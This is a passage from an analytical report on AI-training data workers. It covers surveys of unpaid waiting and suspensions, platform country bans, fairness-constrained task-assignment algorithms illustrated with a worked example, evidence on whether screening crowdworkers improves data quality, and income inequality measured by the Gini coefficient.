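*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* provides some figures for the United States, based on a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA, the union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, conducted the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The union announced the results in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

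Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. A worker at both medians who also waited three hours without pay would average $13.59 an hour, and one who waited eight would average $11.76.

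Suspension was also common. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay during the suspension. Only 14 per cent said that their employer had made the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A former Outlier worker described being suspended for three months after an automated notice about community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template reply, and a manager the worker happened to know eventually restored the account. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason, which is plausible, but the worker never saw the evidence.

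Fifty-three per cent of respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests. One worker, who had used Outlier and other platforms, pointed out that people could pass an unpaid test and still get no work. Unpaid tests are also qualification labour, although a test for a single project may not build a record that helps the worker elsewhere.

These figures cannot be used to estimate how common the problems are among all data workers, because the researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably reached more people with complaints. They would also have missed many people who never got past a platform's first assessment. The report also has some inconsistencies, such as describing the 31 per cent who had been suspended as "nearly a quarter".

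The sample also represents invitation-based platforms poorly. Eighty-one per cent of respondents were employees, and many worked for large vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. Only about 30 people were independent contractors, the usual status on Outlier or Mindrift. Fifty-six per cent of contractors reported unpaid training, compared with 25 per cent of employees, so the overall figures may understate some problems on those platforms.

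### Exclusion by country

A country restriction is normally a filter, since it admits anyone who lives in an eligible country. But workers can't get past it by doing better work, and a platform can change its list of countries overnight. In March 2024, Remotasks, the microtask platform of Scale AI, told workers in Kenya that it was ending operations there "effective immediately". TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* (2024) quoted the email, which also removed recipients from their current projects, however good their records were. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reported that Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month.

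Some workers also lost past earnings. According to an account published by Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers document their own conditions, the payment service AirTM froze workers' accounts over claims that they had obtained funds from Remotasks improperly. AirTM returned the money to Remotasks, which then closed the workers' accounts on 9 March.

Document requirements can exclude people even in countries where a platform operates. Mechanical Turk did not accept US citizens who lived abroad. Alignerr says the workers it pays through Stripe, a payments company, can connect only a bank account from the country on their ID. Migrants with the right skills who live in an accepted country may therefore still have trouble getting paid.

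These barriers have created a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports on a trade in European accounts for AI-training work, and Rahman and Sultana found Bangladeshi workers who posed as Americans. So platforms' figures on where their workers live are probably somewhat wrong, and clients who pay for workers from one country may be getting answers from another.

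## Assignment algorithms and rules that spread work

Filters and pools limit who is eligible for a task, but eligible workers often still outnumber the tasks. An assignment algorithm then decides who gets each task. Platforms that assign work directly rarely publish their procedures, so the best-described methods come from researchers, who have mostly tested them in simulations.

### The assignment problem

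Suppose a client wants 100 photographs labelled, and three workers each have time to label them all. Asha labels 95 per cent of photographs correctly, Ben 90 per cent and Carla 85 per cent. If Asha labels all 100, the client can expect 95 correct labels. If she labels 60 and the others label 20 each, the expected number is 57 + 18 + 17 = 92. A near-equal split of 34, 33 and 33 gives about 90.

In general, the algorithm multiplies each worker's success rate by the number of tasks they get, adds up the results, and looks for the split with the highest total. The budget limits the number of tasks, and nobody can get more than they have time for. If every worker is paid the same per task, the algorithm fills the best worker's time first, then the second best's, and so on. If Asha had time for only 60 photographs, Ben would get 40 and Carla none.

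The size of the accuracy gap between workers does not affect this solution. Ben would get no work even if he were right 94.9 per cent of the time, although giving him half the tasks would then barely lower the accuracy of the client's results.

The platform doesn't know the true success rates either, so it has to estimate them from hidden test questions, client approvals or agreement with other workers. For a task such as rating a chatbot's answer, where reasonable people may disagree, it is unclear what a success rate means.

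### Why the platform has to try other workers

Estimates based on a few tasks are often wrong. If the three workers did ten photographs each, Ben would score higher than Asha about 18 per cent of the time, and Carla would score higher than Asha about 11 per cent of the time.

An algorithm that always picks the worker with the highest score may never correct such a mistake. Suppose Asha's true accuracy is 95 per cent and Ben's is 90, but Asha gets eight of her first ten tasks right and Ben gets nine. Ben then receives all the work, and his score settles near 90 per cent. Asha's score stays at 80 per cent because she gets no more tasks. The client gets five fewer correct labels per hundred than Asha would have provided, and nobody finds out. A newcomer with no score also gets no tasks on which to earn one.

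The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some tasks to workers the platform knows less about. The simplest method is to assign a fixed fraction of tasks at random. If the platform knew the three success rates but still assigned 10 per cent of the photographs at random, Ben and Carla would get about three each and the client could expect 94.5 correct labels. Exploration on this scale loses the client few correct labels, but it gives Ben and Carla very little work.

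A more refined method adds a bonus to each worker's estimated success rate. The bonus is large for people who have done few tasks and shrinks as they do more. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (Li, Liu and Ji, 2019) uses a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2h), where t is the number of rounds so far and h is the number of times the platform has chosen that worker, and caps the sum of the estimate and bonus at 1.

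The algorithm learns slowly with this formula. Throughout a job of 100 photographs, almost any worker with at least three-quarters of their tasks right would still have the maximum score of 1, so the algorithm could not distinguish Asha from Carla. A worker would need about 5,500 tasks by round 10,000 for the bonus to shrink to five percentage points, the gap between Asha and Ben. On a short job with unknown workers, an algorithm that explores this cautiously would therefore share the work almost equally if it broke ties at random.

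Exploration is still not a fairness rule, because it gives Carla work only while the platform is unsure about her. Once her record clearly shows 85 per cent, she gets hardly any.

### Minimum shares, caps and max-min rules

Three kinds of rule spread work even when the platform knows exactly how good each worker is. A minimum-share guarantee gives each available worker at least a fixed fraction of the tasks. A cap limits how many tasks one worker can take. A max-min rule makes the smallest share as large as possible. The table applies each rule to the 100 photographs, with any tasks the rule leaves open going to the best worker still allowed to take them.

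| Rule | Asha | Ben | Carla | Expected correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Cap of 60 per worker | 60 | 40 | 0 | 93 |
| Minimum share of 20% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 92 |
| Cap of 40 per worker | 40 | 40 | 20 | 91 |
| Largest possible smallest share | 34 | 33 | 33 | 90 |

A cap of 60 takes work from Asha but gives none to Carla. A cap of 40 gives Carla work only because Asha and Ben can't finish the job together. If another worker as good as Ben joined, Carla would again get no work.

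A guaranteed minimum share protects a worker directly, but the guarantees can't total more than the work available. If 1,000 workers are available for a job of 100 photographs, the largest equal guarantee is 0.1 per cent each, or a tenth of a photograph. A platform with a large pool would have to apply the guarantee across many jobs or to a smaller group, and even then an equal guarantee couldn't exceed the average share.

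Very different splits can satisfy a max-min rule. If Carla had time for only 15 photographs, no rule could raise the smallest share above 15, so splits of 70, 15 and 15 and of 43, 42 and 15 would both satisfy the max-min rule. The first would give the client about 93 correct labels and the second about 91, but the second would give Ben almost three times as much work. The platform therefore needs another rule to choose between them.

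All these rules distribute tasks, so they would equalize workers' incomes only if every task paid the same. Even then, hourly pay would depend on how fast each person worked.

### How an unmet share raises a worker's priority

Li and colleagues combined exploration, which means trying out workers to learn how well they perform, with a guaranteed minimum share of tasks for each worker. Their method builds on the "multi-armed bandit", a mathematical problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each machine stands for a worker. The platform can choose several workers at once, but some may be "sleeping", or unavailable.

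In each round, the platform checks who is available and picks up to a set number of them. It tries to maximize the average reward per round, such as the number of correct labels, but in the long run it must choose each worker in at least a required fraction of rounds. This fraction can differ between workers. It is measured over all rounds, including those when the worker is away, so the platform can't guarantee 20 per cent of rounds to somebody who is online for only 10 per cent of them.

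The algorithm keeps a running total for each worker, which Li and colleagues call a "debt". It rises by the worker's guaranteed fraction every round and falls by one whenever the worker is chosen, but never below zero. If all tasks matter equally, the algorithm ranks the available workers by this score:

debt + η × (estimated success rate + exploration bonus)

The platform sets η (eta), and a higher value puts more weight on quality. Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla are each guaranteed 20 per cent of tasks, tasks arrive one at a time, and the platform already knows the workers' success rates and needs no exploration bonus. With η at 10, Asha starts with a score of 9.5 and Carla with 8.5. Carla's debt grows by 0.2 with each task that goes to someone else, so she catches up after about five tasks. From then on, she gets roughly one task in five.

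With η at 100, Carla starts 10 points behind and waits through about 50 tasks before getting one. With η at 1,000, she waits through about 500, so a client with 100 photographs would give her none, even though the guarantee holds in the long run. Such a guarantee could be of little help to workers who need money this week.

Li and colleagues proved two things about the algorithm. First, it eventually meets any set of minimum shares that is achievable with a little room to spare. Second, there is a limit on the average reward it loses per round:

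N / 2η + (β₁√(mNT ln T) + β₂N) / T

Here N is the number of workers, m is the most workers the platform can choose at once, T is the number of rounds, and β₁ and β₂ are constants. The first term comes from the guarantee and shrinks as η rises. The second comes from having to learn which workers are good, and it shrinks over time.

The loss is measured against the best allocation that meets the same minimums. In the photograph example, that allocation gives 92 correct labels, so the three correct labels the client loses because of the guarantee are not counted. The limit is also very loose for small jobs. For three workers and 100 photographs, the second term alone allows a loss of almost two correct labels per photograph, although the largest possible loss is one. After a million photographs with η at 100, the limit is about five correct labels per hundred photographs.

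The algorithm did better than this in simulations. In the main simulation, the platform chose up to two of three workers, whose success rates were 40, 50 and 70 per cent, in each of 20,000 rounds. An algorithm without a guarantee chose the weakest worker in 40 per cent of rounds, below the required 50 per cent. The new algorithm met every minimum by the end at all four values of η, from 1 to 1,000. At η = 1,000, however, the weakest worker was below the minimum during the first 10,000 rounds.

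Li and colleagues suggested Mechanical Turk as an application and argued that guaranteed shares would improve workers' satisfaction and participation, but they did not test this on any workers. Their proofs also assume that success rates never change, so they don't cover workers who improve with practice, who may have the most to gain from a guaranteed share.

### A test with people

In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoided the long wait by reserving places in the schedule. With a 20 per cent guarantee, Asha, Ben and Carla would each get one task in every five, and the algorithm would choose who got the other two. Carla would have her 20 photographs by the end of the job.

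They also tested the method on 290 Mechanical Turk workers, who played Tetris online in pairs while the algorithm decided which partner controlled the next seven pieces. Each player was guaranteed at least 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the turns. The weaker players trusted the system more with a minimum of 33 per cent than with 25 per cent. Team scores did not differ significantly, even though a higher minimum gave the better player fewer turns.

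This is encouraging but weak evidence for guaranteed shares. Claure and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 for the overall effect on trust, but their test statistic implies 0.045, which is only just significant. Players' ratings of the system's fairness did not differ significantly between the three minimums. Players received $1 for taking part, so getting fewer turns did not reduce their earnings as it would on a labelling platform.

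### Spreading work to avoid queues

Always choosing the best-rated worker can hurt that worker too. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, simulated 1,000 clients who usually picked the best-rated of 200 workers they knew about. Half the workers gave correct results 90 per cent of the time. Requests piled up with well-rated workers, who then missed deadlines and got bad ratings for it. The reliable workers' average reputation stayed around 0.53, although their true reliability was 0.9.

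This problem arises when clients choose workers separately and can't see how busy each one is. It would be less serious on a list like Mechanical Turk's, where workers decided how many tasks to accept.

Yu's solution, SWORD, has a central system assign tasks. The system scores workers on their reputation and on how far their queue is below a target length. It gives tasks to the highest scorers first, up to the number they can finish in one time step. It also assigns tasks at random 10 per cent of the time. With the settings in Yu's main simulation, one waiting task lowers a worker's score as much as a 25-point drop in reputation. If the three workers were equally fast, Carla with an empty queue would rank above Asha with one task waiting.

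SWORD spreads work because each worker can do a limited number of tasks at once, but it does not guarantee anyone a share. If all 100 photographs arrived together and Asha could do them all in one time step, she would get everything except the random tasks. If each worker could do 50, Carla would still get only random tasks.

Yu tested SWORD on 1,000 simulated workers and 50 simulated clients, who posted tasks in batches of about 40. Yu ran the simulation ten times for each mix of workers, with 1,000 time steps per run. In one mix, 250 workers were right 90 per cent of the time and could do five tasks per step. The other three groups of 250 were right 70, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and worked faster. The table shows how many tasks the 250 most reliable workers got in one run.

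| Method | Average tasks per reliable worker | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Open list, first come, first served | 1,852 | 42 |
| Best-rated workers, with 10% exploration | 520 | 123 |
| Best-rated workers, exploring when too few good ones are well known | 784 | 1,662 |
| Best-rated workers, exploring when behaviour seems to change | 807 | 1,831 |
| SWORD | 4,935 | 228 |

In the third and fourth rows, the standard deviation is more than twice the average because a few workers got most of the tasks. Some got up to 3 per cent of all the work, 30 times an equal share, and others got none. SWORD kept almost every reliable worker fully occupied, since none could do more than 5,000 tasks in a run. It completed 85 per cent of batches in a single time step, compared with 92 per cent for the open list.

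These figures come only from simulation, and they depend heavily on how unreliable the workers are. Yu assumed that half of the workers gave mostly wrong answers, so avoiding that half brought large gains. In the wage study by Hara and colleagues, clients on Mechanical Turk rejected only 0.6 per cent of tasks. Rejections miss many errors, but probably not enough for real workers to be as unreliable as Yu assumed. With workers as good as Asha, Ben and Carla, no algorithm could produce more than about five extra correct labels per hundred compared with splitting the tasks equally.

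Yu's measure of fairness also covers only the most reliable workers. It shows that SWORD treated them alike, but not whether the other workers got a reasonable amount of work.

### Fair shares of effort in newer research

Some recent research treats tasks as burdens and looks for ways to divide the effort fairly. *MMS Allocation for Chores with Item Disposals* (2026), which gives data annotation as an example, starts from each worker's "maximin share". Suppose a worker divides all the tasks into as many bundles as there are workers, then gets the worst bundle. The maximin share is the least effort that bundle can involve. For example, if three workers have 100 photographs to annotate and each photograph takes the same effort, each worker's maximin share is 34 photographs.

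Real tasks are harder to divide, because people differ in what they find difficult and nobody can do half a task. Sometimes assigning every task would give at least one person more than their share. The paper therefore allows the platform to leave tasks unassigned and examines how few it can leave.

*The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025) uses a similar limit for couriers, under which none should bear a greater burden than they would under an almost equal division. The paper focuses on work where pay does not depend on the individual task, such as delivering post for a fixed salary.

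For pieceworkers, these guarantees act as caps on workload. They would protect someone with too much work, but the Mindrift workers who waited months for tasks had too little. Someone who gets no tasks makes no effort, so an algorithm could meet the guarantee while leaving them without income.

*Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (2025) is closer to microtask work because it includes pay. The platform sets a payment for success on each task and then assigns every task. It aims for an allocation where no worker would prefer another's tasks and pay, and effort is always at least as worthwhile as shirking. All three papers are theoretical, so they can't show how paid workers would respond to such rules.

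### Limits on real platforms

Prolific has a setting, the "naivety distribution rate", that spreads work towards less experienced people. According to Prolific's guide for programmers, *Create a draft study*, the rate balances the speed of a study against the participants' inexperience. At a rate of zero, everyone eligible gets access at the same time. If the client does not choose a rate, Prolific calculates one from the study's filters and number of places.

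This implies that, at other rates, some people get access before others. But Prolific's *Which participants will take my study?* describes the system as "currently disabled" for researchers. Perhaps Prolific still applies its own rate but no longer lets researchers change it.

The same page says the system improves data quality by preventing very experienced participants from dominating studies, so fairness is not its only purpose. When several filters leave few eligible people, Prolific says it may prioritise filling the study quickly, which could make the allocation less fair.

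By default, Prolific also limits each participant to one submission per study. If each photograph were a separate submission, Asha could label only one and the client would need 100 people. But clients can raise or remove the limit, and one submission can contain many photographs. The limit also doesn't stop someone from taking many different studies. Prolific's programming interface has rate limits too, but those are meant to stop clients from launching too many small studies.

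None of these measures guarantees workers a minimum share of tasks. Prolific tells participants that it has systems to distribute studies equally but cannot guarantee studies every day.

CloudResearch's *What is the Naivete feature?* describes a tool that let researchers on Mechanical Turk exclude a chosen portion of the most active workers to find people new to experiments. It reports that the most active 1 per cent of workers took about 21 per cent of all tasks, and the most active 10 per cent took about 74 per cent. Work can evidently become very concentrated even when workers choose their own tasks from a list.

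The clearest example of a cap meant to share income comes from Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays people, many of them in villages, to record speech and do other data work. TIME reported in 2023 that a worker could earn at most about $1,500 in total, roughly the average annual income in India, before someone else took their place. The cap may still apply, because Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) profiles a worker who had earned exactly $1,500.

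Few workers can have reached the cap. By January 2026, Karya had signed up 134,565 workers and paid them $3.2 million, an average of about $24 each. Even if all the money had gone to workers who reached the cap, there would be only about 2,100 of them. Karya's chief executive told TIME that a shortage of work was the main limit on its growth, and that shortage must matter far more to most of its workers than the cap does.

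## Whether selection improves the work

In the photograph example, giving tasks to Ben and Carla costs the client correct labels because Asha really is better and the platform can tell. Clients who restrict tasks to selected workers assume that the same is true of real people. Their argument is about efficiency and has four premises:

1. Workers differ substantially in the quality of their work.
2. A worker's record predicts how good their next piece of work will be.
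3. No other way of finding good workers is as cheap.
4. The better work is worth more than whatever the restriction costs.

### Kummerfeld's experiment

Kummerfeld tested the first two premises by giving the same two language tasks to workers with different records. He sorted workers in the United States into 15 groups by approval rate (97–98, 98–99 or 99–100 per cent) and number of approved tasks (five bands, the highest starting at 5,000). Between 12 and 15 workers from each group completed each task.

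In the first task, which was unusual for crowdwork, workers read a 244-word document and marked every phrase that referred to either of two entities. Kummerfeld scored them out of 100, counting both missed and wrong phrases against them, and treated 80 or more as a good effort. In the second task, workers rated how positive or negative ten short texts were. He accepted an average error below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, because two students in his laboratory had averaged 0.11 and 0.09.

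Workers with approval rates below 99 per cent did poorly on both tasks. On the first, fewer than a quarter of them reached the cut-off. Among workers at 99 per cent or above, those with more approved tasks did better. Many more people did well on the second task, where the groups with the fewest and the most approved tasks did better than those in between. Kummerfeld concluded that clients could lower a threshold of 5,000 approved tasks to 2,500 without much effect on quality, and that the effect of going lower depended on the task.

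His finding about approval rates is fairly solid for the first task, since the ten groups below 99 per cent had 141 workers between them. His finding about the number of approved tasks is much weaker, because it compares single groups of about 15. If half the workers with a certain record would do well, a random group of 15 would quite often contain as few as five good workers or as many as ten. Distinguishing a 65 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one would take about 170 workers per group. The dip in the middle on the second task may well be due to chance, as it is hard to see why moderate experience would make people worse at judging a text.

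The experiment therefore can't show that requiring 2,500 approved tasks works as well as requiring 5,000, but it also gives clients no good reason to insist on 5,000. At Kummerfeld's figure of 140 seconds per task, the lower threshold would spare each newcomer about 100 hours of qualifying work.

Even a useful filter wrongly admits or excludes many workers. In a follow-up with workers who passed a filter requiring at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99 per cent approval rate, 60 out of 92 reached the cut-off on the first task. The remaining third did not, and some of the workers the filter excluded would have done well.

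Experienced workers may also do better partly because they know which tasks to avoid. 657 people opened the first task and returned it unfinished, three times as many as completed it. Returns were more common in the groups that performed better.

### How the approval rate lost its value

A high approval rate used to be a good sign that a worker would pay attention. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025) describes an influential 2014 study that recommended an approval threshold of 95 per cent. In the study's first experiment, only 2.6 per cent of workers above the threshold failed an attention check, compared with 33.9 per cent of those below it. One such check asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack. In the second experiment, workers who had completed more than 500 tasks did somewhat better than those who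 had completed fewer than 100. But the researchers then found only 30 people with approval rates below 90 per cent in ten days of searching, so even at that time the filter may have excluded few people.

By 2024, the same threshold, an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, made almost no difference. Shimoni and Axelrod gave more than 1,300 Mechanical Turk workers questionnaires that included five simple checks, one of which asked whether a person diagnosed with cancer was likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20 per cent of ordinary workers passed all five, whether or not they met the threshold.

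Hauser, Moss and colleagues blame poor data on clients' reluctance to reject bad work (*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, 2022). University ethics boards often forbid researchers to withhold payment, and checking answers takes time. Researchers using CloudResearch rejected only 0.5 per cent of 40 million submissions, although studies of survey data typically find that 8 to 12 per cent of responses are poor.

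If a tenth of submissions were poor and clients never rejected a good one, they would have rejected one poor submission in 20. A worker who did only poor work would then have had an approval rate of about 95 per cent, just enough to pass the usual filter.

Prolific's cap on rejections protects workers from the kind of damage AI Insights did with unfair rejections on Mechanical Turk. But if the cap also leads clients to approve more bad work, approval rates become a less reliable measure of who does good work.

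A stricter threshold did not solve the problem on Mechanical Turk. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Zhang, Mille and colleagues recruited 200 workers with approval rates of at least 99 per cent and more than 1,000 approved tasks. Of these, 62 failed an attention check that told them to ignore the question and select particular answers. The second premise was therefore roughly true of Mechanical Turk in the early 2010s and much less so ten years later.

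### Masters and vetted lists

Platforms and outside firms can select workers using more information than the approval rate. The evidence on Amazon's Masters is mixed, mainly because some of the studies are poor tests. Loepp and Kelly (2020) replicated several classic experiments with both Masters and ordinary workers but, as Shimoni and Axelrod point out, did not directly compare the quality of the two groups' data.

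In *Master Turkers*, Trenge and Griffith (2024) found that Masters gave less consistent answers than other workers. On a self-esteem questionnaire, the Masters' consistency score was 0.34, compared with 0.76 for the others. Trenge and Griffith also describe two studies by Rouse (2020), neither of which found that Masters did better.

But Trenge and Griffith relied on workers to say whether they were Masters, and paid 12 cents for a survey that took over four minutes on average. Half the sample said they were Masters, and 48 per cent of those had used Mechanical Turk for less than a year, although Amazon considered length of service when awarding the status. Many were probably not Masters, in which case the study may mostly show that people who make false claims also answer carelessly.

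Shimoni and Axelrod's study is the better test because they recruited Masters through Amazon's own setting. At least 90 per cent of Masters passed all five checks. When the researchers asked the same questions twice in different words, the Masters' two sets of answers had an average correlation of about 0.7, compared with 0.2 or less for ordinary workers. A second experiment with another questionnaire gave similar results.

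Masters also cost little extra. Amazon charged most researchers a fee of 40 per cent of the reward, plus another 5 per cent for Masters, so an answer with a $1 reward cost $1.45 from a Master and $1.40 from an ordinary worker. If a client paid everyone but used only the answers of people who passed all five checks, each usable answer would cost at most $1.61 from Masters and at least $7 from ordinary workers. This comparison is a little harsh on ordinary workers, because the cancer question accepted only the most extreme of seven answers. Without that question, about 40 per cent of them passed, so each usable answer would cost about $3.50.

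Workers on CloudResearch's approved list also did well. Hauser and colleagues compared them with workers whom CloudResearch had blocked and with a sample that met only the standard filter of a 95 per cent approval rate and 100 approved tasks. Each group had about 300 people.

| Measure | Approved list | Standard filter | Blocked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of six | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
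| Attention checks passed, out of four | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soft drink | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, ran nearly the same political survey before and after CloudResearch began vetting participants. In June 2020, people who agreed with a set of statements also tended to agree with statements that meant the opposite. A month later, people from the approved list answered consistently. The surveys sampled different people at different times, but vetting is the only obvious explanation for such a large change in a month.

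CloudResearch employees co-wrote both studies, and the company sold access to the list. Still, Hauser and colleagues registered their study in advance, and researchers from outside the company analyzed the data for Rivera and colleagues' study.

A better screen can also exclude fewer people. CloudResearch had approved about 100,000 workers, some of whom may no longer have been active. Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole site with a 99 per cent approval rate and at least 1,000 approved tasks. A client who switched from that filter to the approved list would probably have had many more people to choose from, including some who had not yet done 1,000 tasks.

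### What a test costs

The third premise is that using a worker's record is the cheapest way to select workers. Zhang and colleagues provide unusually full figures for the main alternative, testing people. They wanted workers to judge computer-written summaries of documents. Their 200 recruits first studied examples, then assessed three summaries on six points each, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original. Only 26 passed the attention check and made no more than one mistake. Those 26 could go on to a second stage of ten tasks, lasting nearly an hour, and 12 finished it.

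The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found. That would add about four cents per judgement if each worker made 1,000 judgements, but $1.43 if each made 30.

The cost was low partly because the first stage paid only $2 an hour. If it had paid $7.50, the rate for the second stage, the total would have been about $1,284, or $107 per worker found. A filter on approved tasks is still cheaper for the client, because it is free. But it is free because workers have already done the qualification labour, so the third premise is true only if we ignore that labour.

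The selected workers agreed with each other more than untested workers did. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a score that is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. On a further summary task, the score was 0.534 among eight of the selected workers and 0.080 among 276 people who met the same basic filters but had not taken the test. It was 0.513 among eight workers from CloudResearch's ready-made list, so the test did only slightly better than that list.

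Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of experts. Zhang and colleagues say the margin of error, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to support a conclusion. However, ten questions would give a margin that wide. With 50 independent questions it would be about −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong match with the experts.

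Kummerfeld recommends that clients offer a short paid task to almost anyone, then keep the workers who do well. Zhang and colleagues let only experienced workers take their test, so their results don't show how well this would work for newcomers.

### Fraud and AI-written answers

Screening has become more important now that a chatbot can fill in a survey. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States, all with approval rates above 98 per cent, in July and August 2025. They recorded typing and pasting to detect answers written with AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected AI use by fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, but neither problem could plausibly explain such a large gap.

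AI use on Mechanical Turk had evidently been growing for some time. Xu and Malkin cite an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46 per cent of workers there used AI to summarise text. When the site closed, The Next Web mentioned a 2023 finding of up to 46 per cent, which appears to be the same estimate.

The approval rate does little to identify workers who submit AI-written answers. AI models can pass ordinary attention checks, and clients who don't notice AI-written answers will approve them. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI, so their study presumably didn't harm those workers' records.

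In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) used 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Among 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite in over 96 per cent of the pairs. In samples of 100 people each from Prolific and Connect, those who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with its opposite in most pairs. Common attention checks did not fix the problem on Mechanical Turk. Prolific, which had an interest in the result, says in its summary of the study that using workers with a high reputation did not fix it either.

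These results suggest that vetting workers before they join a platform works better than filtering them by approval rate afterwards. Prolific and Connect may have had other advantages, such as better pay or fewer people who treated surveys as a full-time job.

People can fail a check without being frauds. In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) went through the figures from a critical study by Webb and Tangney, which assessed 529 respondents. Eligibility rules removed 193 of them and a quiz about the consent form removed 136, while attention checks removed only 16. Counting all these people as bad workers exaggerates how much a client gains by selecting good ones.

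Some measures against AI use don't require selecting workers. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to use it. Fewer than five had used it without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but made the data worse, perhaps because careless workers were still careless without a chatbot. The survey was done before AI agents that can operate a web browser became widely available, so AI use may since have increased on Prolific too.

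For some work, the efficiency argument now favours using AI instead of any crowdworker. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 people through Connect and asked each to classify 20 texts from one of several published studies. AI models agreed with the original human coders more closely than these recruits did. A client who cares only about this kind of agreement would have little reason to look for better workers.

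### When agreement hides bias

The fourth premise is weakest when the client wants to know what people think. Suppose 40 per cent of the public would find a chatbot's answer rude. Two people picked at random would agree about it 52 per cent of the time. If only 10 per cent of a screened pool found it rude, two of its members would agree 82 per cent of the time. The client's data would look much more reliable, but would put the share of the public who find the answer rude 30 percentage points too low.

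Screening can unintentionally make a pool of workers less varied. In Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment, the Masters were 45 years old on average, while the ordinary workers were in their early thirties. A test can also select for opinions. To pass Zhang and colleagues' test, workers could disagree with the researchers on at most one of 18 judgements. These included whether a summary captured the most important information, which the researchers considered the most subjective point.

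When the selected workers later rated summaries on that same point, the highest agreement score between any two of them was 0.55. The highest between any two of three researchers in the field was 0.268. The workers may have been more careful than the researchers, but the test may also have selected people who think alike.

AI use makes high agreement even harder to interpret. Workers who paste in answers from the same chatbot will tend to agree, so a client who keeps the workers with the highest agreement could end up selecting chatbot users. Disagreement can also be a sign that a text is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the Connect participants disagreed more about texts that also divided AI models or human coders. If a client removed the workers who disagreed, those texts would seem clearer than they are.

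An unscreened pool doesn't necessarily represent the public. In Rivera and colleagues' unvetted sample, 70 per cent of participants said they were men, 45 per cent said they were Black, and the average participant leaned conservative. The vetted samples had more women than men, were over 70 per cent white and leaned liberal. Rivera and colleagues doubted that the unvetted participants had described themselves truthfully. Vetting may therefore have removed false answers rather than real conservatives, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the sample less representative.

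Kummerfeld acknowledges that screening could bias the results of subjective tasks, and suggests giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. This works only if the members of a group who pass the screening think like those who fail it. If the only young people who pass a test are those who share its author's taste, counting their answers twice won't show what other young people think. It is safer to screen people with questions that have undisputed answers than with questions that call for the kind of judgement the client wants to collect. An undisputed question might ask whether a runner is likely to be tired after a marathon in extreme heat.

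## Income inequality among workers

Restricting tasks to selected workers gives some workers more work than others. Its effect on inequality depends on whether we measure hourly pay, total earnings or share of tasks.

Suppose Asha, Ben and Carla each label a third of the photographs for ten cents per photograph. They earn the same amount, but if Asha takes 20 minutes and Carla takes 40, Asha earns twice as much per hour. If they all work at the same speed and Asha gets 60 photographs while Carla gets 20, their hourly pay is the same but Asha earns three times as much in total. A filter that keeps Carla out of better-paid tasks lowers her hourly pay. One that leaves her without work for half the day lowers her total earnings, but may not change her hourly pay if the calculation leaves out the time she spends waiting.

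### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale that starts at 0, when everyone has the same, and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. For n people with amounts x₁ to xₙ and an average of x̄, it is

Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / 2n²x̄

where the sum covers every pair of people, counted in both directions. In a 60/20/20 split of 100 tasks, Asha's total differs by 40 from Ben's and from Carla's, and theirs are equal. Counted in both directions, the differences add up to 160. Dividing by 2 × 9 × 33.3, or 600, gives 0.27.

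| Split of 100 tasks | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0.67 |
| 60/40/0 | 0.40 |
| 60/20/20 | 0.27 |
| Equal | 0 |

With only three people, the highest possible value is 0.67. A guaranteed share of 20 per cent reduces inequality more than a cap of 60 tasks does, although the client loses almost the same number of correct labels either way.

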